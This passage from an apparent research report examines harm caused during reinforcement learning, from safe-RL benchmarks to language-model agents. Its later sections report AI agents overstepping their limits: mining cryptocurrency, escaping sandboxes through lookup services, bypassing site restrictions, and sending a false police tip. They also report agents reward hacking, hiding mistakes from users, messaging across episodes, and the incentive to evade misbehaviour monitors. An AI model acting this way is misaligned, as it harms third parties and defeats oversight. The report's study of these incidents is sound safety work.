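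Ma and colleagues prove that if a suitable action always exists, an optimal policy for this problem never breaks the constraint from a safe start. They then trained Safety Gym's point robot to reach a goal in four set-ups with different kinds and sizes of obstacle, with five runs of each. SSAC's converged policies had no violations, while CPO and the two Lagrangian methods, which also had a limit of zero, still had a small number after converging.

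SSAC still committed a few violations early in training, so the learning process was not safe even though the optimal policy was safe in theory and the learned policy was safe in the tests. Ma and colleagues list these violations as a limitation and suggest teaching the agent how the safety index behaves before it starts to act.

They also report that SSAC's cost rate converged to zero. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the rate tends to zero whenever the harm stops, however much of it there was. A learner that takes 500 unsafe steps at the start and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.005 after 100,000 steps and 0.0005 after a million.

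The same pattern appeared in a simulated left turn at a busy junction, modelled on a real one. SSAC's cost rate from collisions fell to about 0.5 per cent, while the other methods kept having collisions. Ma and colleagues traced SSAC's remaining collisions to a flaw in the traffic simulator that occasionally made other vehicles drive into the agent's car after it had stopped.

### Keeping the limit from the first episode

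A learner can avoid the early violations if it has a way out of danger before it starts learning. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called MASE that relies on an emergency stop. The agent may take an action only if the action's estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, fits within the episode's remaining allowance. If no action qualifies, the agent stops and returns to its starting state.

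The agent also receives a penalty for the action that led to a stop. The penalty is small while the cost estimates are uncertain and grows as they improve. Many stops early in training are false alarms, so a large penalty then would teach the agent to avoid safe places.

The tests used the point and the car on the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, with obstacles in fixed positions so that a safe solution existed. The limit of 20 applied to every episode, not just to the average. Each algorithm had five runs. TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO broke the limit repeatedly, especially early in training but also after converging. Sauté RL, which is designed for such strict limits, broke it in some episodes. MASE stayed within it in every episode, but its converged policy earned less reward than the others.

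These results do not isolate the learning process as well as the SSAC experiments do, because the standard methods' final policies were also unsafe. The comparison also disadvantages CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which are designed to control average cost. A policy with an average cost of exactly 20 could exceed 20 in half of its episodes and still satisfy its algorithm's constraint.

The emergency stop probably accounts for much of MASE's success. Each step in these tasks has a safety cost of 0 or 1, so, ignoring discounting, any agent could stay within the limit of 20 by stopping when its total reached 20. Stopping is free in a simulator, but Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a real stop may require expensive human intervention, especially in a remote or hazardous place. They also attribute MASE's lower reward to the stops, because an agent that keeps returning to the start explores less.

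Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, tried to do without such a way out. They changed existing methods in two ways. First, the agent can see how much of its allowance is left, because a risky short cut may be acceptable for a robot that has not bumped into anything but unacceptable for one that has used up its allowance. Second, the limit starts out stricter than necessary and relaxes during training. In the Safety Gym tests, it rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

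They measured safety during training by the cost rate, as Ray and colleagues had recommended. On the point and car tasks, their method had a lower cost rate than the other algorithms they tested, including a steadier version of the Lagrangian update. It earned about as much reward as that version. Their method needed more training because the agent in effect learned a series of policies, one for each limit.

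A stricter starting limit made the first burst of violations smaller but did not remove it. Sootla and colleagues say their model-free approach cannot avoid such a burst without further assumptions about the environment, the same obstacle found in the theory.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers differ a good deal in whether they report harm during training.

*CRAX*, a benchmark from June 2026, reports both, although the figures for training are in an appendix. Its measure of cumulative violation is the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. Unlike the cost rate, this measure leaves out permitted cost, so a learner that never exceeds the limit scores zero.

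The appendix shows that P3O, a variant of PPO that penalises violations, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. But it also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight, and on a task where a simulated humanoid has to move fast, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

*MC-CPO* (2026), which concerns tutoring software, plots the violation rate from the start of training. The simulated tutor could take an exploitative action that earned almost the highest possible return but broke the teaching constraints. An unconstrained learner learned to choose this action almost always and violated the constraints in almost every training episode. Adding a filter to the finished policy did not reduce these violations, because the filter ran only during evaluation. The paper's constrained method kept violations near zero after an initial period.

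Other measures appear to cover training but leave out important parts of it. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs in which the average cost exceeded the limit, but starts counting only after the first 30 per cent of training. A learner that broke the limit in every one of its first 300 epochs out of 1,000, and in none after that, would be recorded as having no violations. *CAPSULE* (2026) counts violations in ten evaluation episodes after each update. These counts show how the policy improves, but if evaluation leaves out the exploratory actions, they describe $\pi_n$ and not the behaviour $b_n$ that the agent trained with.

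Some papers assess only the finished policy. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained each method ten times, picked one saved version of the policy from each run and tested it in 1,000 episodes. These tests give a precise estimate of how safe the chosen policy is, but they don't measure harm during training.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards only among methods that meet the cost limit. Whether a method meets it can depend on when training stops, so checking only the final policy can miss unsafe policies earlier in training. On the point robot's goal task, neither of the paper's two methods met the limit of 25 after one million steps, but one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3.

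Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, leave out harm during training because they want policies with no violations in use and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. They state that safe exploration is beyond their scope. This is reasonable if the assumption holds. But both they and Milosevic and colleagues use Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, which does count violations in training, describes the suite's original purpose as testing whether agents can learn without sacrificing safety. A good score on Safety Gymnasium may therefore refer to the trained policy alone or to the whole training run, depending on the paper.

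These papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulated counterexample, such as SSAC's early violations, refutes a general guarantee as well as a real counterexample would. Simulations are much less informative about how much harm to expect from a real machine.

One reason is that designers decide how dangerous a simulated world is. Ray and colleagues say their environments are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but don't simulate them exactly, and they deliberately put many obstacles in the harder environments. The count can also include accidents unrelated to the agent's driving, as the stray collisions in the traffic simulator show.

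Simulated harm also has few consequences. In Safety Gym, a robot can drive through a hazard zone, which is a circle on the ground, and keep learning. A real robot that hits a pillar may break, ending the run before it gains the experience that later made the simulated robot safe. Harm counts from simulators therefore cannot simply be applied to real robots, even if the simulated obstacles are realistic.

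The simulator also gives the agent a correct signal at every step for whether it has done something unsafe. In a real office, someone has to notice the cracked vase and record it. If the cost signal misses half of the accidents, a learner that appears to meet its limit may be causing twice the permitted harm.

As in the filter tests described earlier, published counts of harm usually leave out the preparatory runs. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings of each class of algorithm by hand, and on a real machine the accidents in those trial runs would add to the total.

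The length of the runs is another obstacle. Wendl and colleagues' remote-controlled car takes 60 actions a second. At that rate, Safety Gym's 10 million steps would take about 46 hours of continuous driving, and Doggo's 100 million would take 19 days. A car that exactly met the target cost rate would spend about 69 minutes of the 46 hours doing something unsafe.

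## Training runs on physical machines and live computer systems

Few owners would accept 69 minutes of unsafe driving from a real car. Developers usually let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator and put only the finished policy on the physical machine. The cleaning robot can break ten thousand simulated vases while learning a policy that breaks none in a real office.

Training in a simulator first works only if nothing the agent does there has effects outside it. The simulator must also be close enough to reality that the agent has little left to learn when it moves to the real system.

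"Close enough" is a strict requirement. Suppose that at every step the simulator's probability for any event differs from the true probability by at most $\epsilon$. A policy that never has an accident in the simulator can still have one within $H$ real steps, with a probability of up to

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^H.$$

To see why, imagine running the simulator and the office side by side. One can match their random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at each step, and neither has an accident while their states match. For an evening of 1,000 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the chance of an accident is therefore at most about 63 per cent. Getting this bound below 1 per cent takes an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00001.

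The bound covers the worst case, so some simulator errors, such as the wrong carpet colour, may do no harm. But simulators are probably least accurate in the situations that lead to accidents, because designers have the fewest records of them. Training can also turn a small error into learned behaviour. If a simulated vase never tips over at a light touch and the quickest route brushes past it, the robot will learn that route.

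When the simulator is a poor match for the real machine, the agent has to keep learning on the machine, as Wendl and colleagues' remote-controlled car did after starting with a cautious policy. A robot that trains for a million simulated evenings and thirty real ones does 99.997 per cent of its training harmlessly in simulation, but it can still burn down the office on the first real evening.

### Learning on the machine itself

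Some researchers have trained robots without a simulator. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) laid a four-legged robot on its back and rewarded it for getting upright, standing and moving forward. In about an hour, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

The reward did not protect the robot while it was still thrashing on the floor. A filter smoothed rapid motor commands, which might have damaged the motors, and a person moved the robot back whenever it reached the edge of the training area. Falls did little harm, and the robot had to learn to get up anyway.

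Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a real car to follow a lane from camera images in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018). The car earned reward for forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over. In the best case, the car learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road in 11 episodes, which took about 15 minutes.

This run is close to the case this report is about. Leaving the lane ends the episode and cuts off the reward, so a policy that scores well on that road has to stay in its lane. But the car learned where the lane was from the times it started to leave it, and a person with a hand near the wheel kept those from becoming accidents.

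In one industrial cooling system, hard limits rather than a person restricted the agent's exploration. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learned to regulate temperature and airflow in a large data centre with little prior knowledge. For a few hours, it varied the controls at random, within a range the engineers considered safe, to learn how the server floor responded. It then used the resulting model to choose its settings. A heavier penalty for overheating wouldn't have changed the agent's behaviour during those first hours, because it wasn't yet following the reward.

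In all three cases the protection came from outside the reward. The evidence is also thin, because hardware is slow and expensive, and experiments on it seldom include enough runs to rule out a serious risk. If each run had a 45 per cent chance of a bad accident, five runs would still all go well about one time in twenty. Researchers also tend to choose machines that can survive their mistakes, and projects that wreck their robots early probably don't get published.

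### How a language-model agent explores

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. When the model acts as an agent, it also writes commands. A tool runs each command on a computer and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. The agent's actions can therefore include anything the computer will do in response to typed commands.

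*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the ROCK, ROLL, iFlow and DT joint team, describes how such an agent learns. The team built ROME, an open-source agent that works mainly on programming tasks. During training, the agent attempts each task over many turns, and a scoring program gives each attempt a single number. The learning algorithm uses the attempts and their scores to update the model, which then makes the next attempts.

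REINFORCE, the algorithm that ROME's method refines, makes the steps of an attempt more likely if the attempt scored well. In a common form of it, the agent makes $K$ attempts $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K$ at the same task, with scores $R_1, \ldots, R_K$ and an average of $\bar R$. The model's parameters $\theta$ then change by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - \bar R)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_k).$$

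The gradient term gives the direction that makes attempt $\tau_k$ more probable, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts to repair a faulty program pass the tests and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.3, so each successful attempt gets a weight of 0.7 and each failure gets −0.3. ROME's version assigns credit to whole chunks of interaction with the tools instead of single tokens, which makes long tasks easier to learn.

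The agent in this procedure explores because sampling from the same probabilities gives different attempts. It doesn't add separate random actions as epsilon-greedy exploration does, so in the earlier notation $b_n$ and $\pi_n$ are the same. Uniformly random tokens would be useless here, because with 100,000 tokens to choose from, the chance of typing a particular 20-token command is one in $10^{100}$.

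Exploration can work only because the model has already learned ways of behaving before reinforcement learning begins. ROME's developers first trained it on about 500 billion tokens of mostly programming tasks, and then on about 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour from stronger models working in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. They then trained it on good examples in two rounds.

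These habits make the agent unlikely to wipe a disk by typing nonsense, but whatever it does try is likely to work. Amodei and colleagues suspected that this kind of coherent exploration is more dangerous than random actions.

The number of attempts matters too. If an agent opens a forbidden connection in one attempt in 100,000, a developer who reads a thousand transcripts will almost certainly see none, but a training run of a million attempts will contain about ten.

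The score may not discourage forbidden connections either. Suppose it depends only on whether the repaired program passes its tests, and that opening the connection neither helps nor hinders the repair. Attempts that open the connection then have the same average score as attempts that don't. The weights $R_k - \bar R$ for attempts that open it average out to zero, so learning has no steady tendency to remove the habit. For the same reason, a policy that repairs programs perfectly and also opens forbidden connections gets the same top score as one that only repairs programs. A task like this has unsafe optimal policies as well as safe ones, although no one would notice this from reading the task description.

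### The ROME incident

Early one morning, the cloud provider's firewall reported a burst of violations from the servers training ROME. They included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach machines on the internal network. According to *Let It Flow*, ROME's developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured outbound connection or an intruder.

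The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its reinforcement learning records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs for those episodes contained the commands that had started the traffic. In one case, the agent had opened a connection from a server to an outside machine, which could have let someone reach the server despite the defences against incoming traffic. It had also mined cryptocurrency on some of the processors reserved for training. The agent had not been instructed to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

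The team trained ROME in a sandbox system that ran each task in an isolated environment with restricted network access and was supposed to contain any damage. A firewall outside the sandbox raised the alarm. Without that firewall, the team might have noticed only a higher bill, because the training curves had shown no sign of a problem.

In response, the developers searched the logs of their whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, ignoring limits people had set, and deceptive or hard-to-audit behaviour. They then built tasks that deliberately tempt the agent to misbehave, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a short cut. For each task, they produced example solutions that avoided the danger, for use in later training. This gives the agent better behaviour to start from, but it doesn't ensure that the reward accounts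 for every harm.

The incident is good evidence that reinforcement learning can cause real harm while it is under way. However, it is one team's account and gives no rates, so one can't tell whether learning made the behaviour more common. The agent may have learned that extra connections and computing power sometimes help. The team seems to read it this way, since it calls the actions instrumental side effects. Or the behaviour may have been a rare leftover from earlier training that was bound to appear over many attempts. Counts from the beginning and end of the runs would help distinguish these explanations.

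The team also does not show that the optimal policy under its reward was safe. If the score ignored mining, that policy probably wasn't safe. The incident is therefore not a clean counterexample like the two-action task. It is more useful as a warning about assuming that optimal policies are safe. A designer would have had to anticipate cryptocurrency mining while writing tests for computer programs to prove that every optimal policy for ROME's tasks was safe.

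### When the simulator leaks

A sandbox serves as the simulator for a language-model agent, and the ROME case was not the only leak from one. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access to it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent was working on an information-search task and found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up website addresses.

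The accounts differ slightly on what the agent was doing there. Kahn describes a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating, and an agent undergoing tests. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) both place the episode in training. The direct harm seems to have been slight. The agent sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France.

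The slow response is more worrying than the queries. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes of receiving it, according to Hindustan Times. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. Most proofs about safety filters and backup policies assume that the intervention happens at the next step, but this delay gave the agent time to do something worse.

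OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes a month before the September breach. In July, thousands of its agents had broken out during testing, and hundreds had taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. After the September breach, OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that OpenAI later restarted training, but with no internet access for its frontier models until it has stronger safeguards.

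Watching a real training run can reveal problems that proofs and simulations miss. A proof starts from a list of states and actions, and a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. Neither could have revealed that an address-lookup service would carry questions to a chatbot, because anyone who had thought of that route would have closed it. A real run can also test the people and the off-switch, which formal models usually leave out.

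Training on live computer systems can also show that episodes assumed to be separate are not. OpenAI found models using an internal software repository to exchange requests and replies across separate training samples while they looked for missing files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The models never found the files, but their messages remained after the episodes ended.

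Observation is a poor way to establish that no harm occurred, because some harm may go undetected. The agent's own records are unreliable evidence. IT-Online also reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, many instances wrote instructions to conceal mistakes from the user into the summaries they used to continue their work. ROME's developers had a firewall that did not depend on anything the agent wrote.

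*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest search so far, a scan of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and one of Anthropic's Claude models then reviewed them. The scan found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew of, all from cybersecurity evaluations, and no others of similar or greater severity.

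This is somewhat reassuring about severe harm in training. However, the total includes evaluations and other logs as well as training, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for training alone. An earlier, smaller search also missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

### Training environments that reward the wrong thing

Anthropic has found many less dramatic problems in training. Its developers use a large and changing collection of training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. Some of these environments make cheating possible, and some can't be solved without it, so the optimal policy in them is to cheat.

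Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks and faulty configuration. Automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

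The claim that "the optimal policy is safe" would have to hold in every one of these environments. If a training run uses 1,000 environments and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault, the chance that none is faulty is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000.

Two months before the freeze, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to write notes to a reviewer on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic went back to a saved copy from before the model learned this, changed the environments and resumed training. Restoring a saved copy can undo what a model has learned, because that harm is all in its parameters, but it could not have undone the traffic that ROME sent to an outside machine.

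Sometimes a leak and a faulty reward occur together. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model occasionally bypassed network restrictions in its training environment and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. Unlike ROME's mining, this could help the agent finish the task. An algorithm that reinforces high-scoring behavior will then make such escapes more frequent, unless something blocks them or the scoring accounts for them.

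Blocking misbehaviour during training can teach an agent to evade detection. If getting caught lowers the score and going undetected does not, the update favours attempts that go undetected. This doesn't happen in an evaluation, because the agent doesn't learn from being caught. During the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect misbehaviour by agents. It had built a similar classifier for evaluations, but modified the training version to avoid giving agents an incentive to evade it.

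To find out what faulty environments do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. It then tested the model with another language model simulating every tool, so that no command could reach a real system. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

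Comparing one model before and after training gives stronger evidence of cause than any of the incidents, although Anthropic deliberately chose bad environments. The simulator also worked as intended, since the attacks had no real targets and harmed no one.

### Harm on real websites outside training

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) mostly covers incidents that were not training accidents. It describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

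Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to finish the calculation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later.

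These actions took place in evaluations and in the company's own use of its models. They show that a test can reach the outside world when its designers run it on live websites, as developers do by default with public web-search benchmarks. For the main question, they are evidence about learned policies, not about harm during learning.

Training may have contributed to this behavior. Anthropic is fixing or removing environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, according to Search Engine Journal, and is still reviewing transcripts, including those from training environments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. A model could learn to work around obstacles in a sealed environment, where doing so causes no damage, and first cause harm when it does the same on someone's website. It is uncertain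 whether that happened in these cases. Many of them began with an unclear or impossible task, which may have been enough to make a persistent agent look for a workaround.
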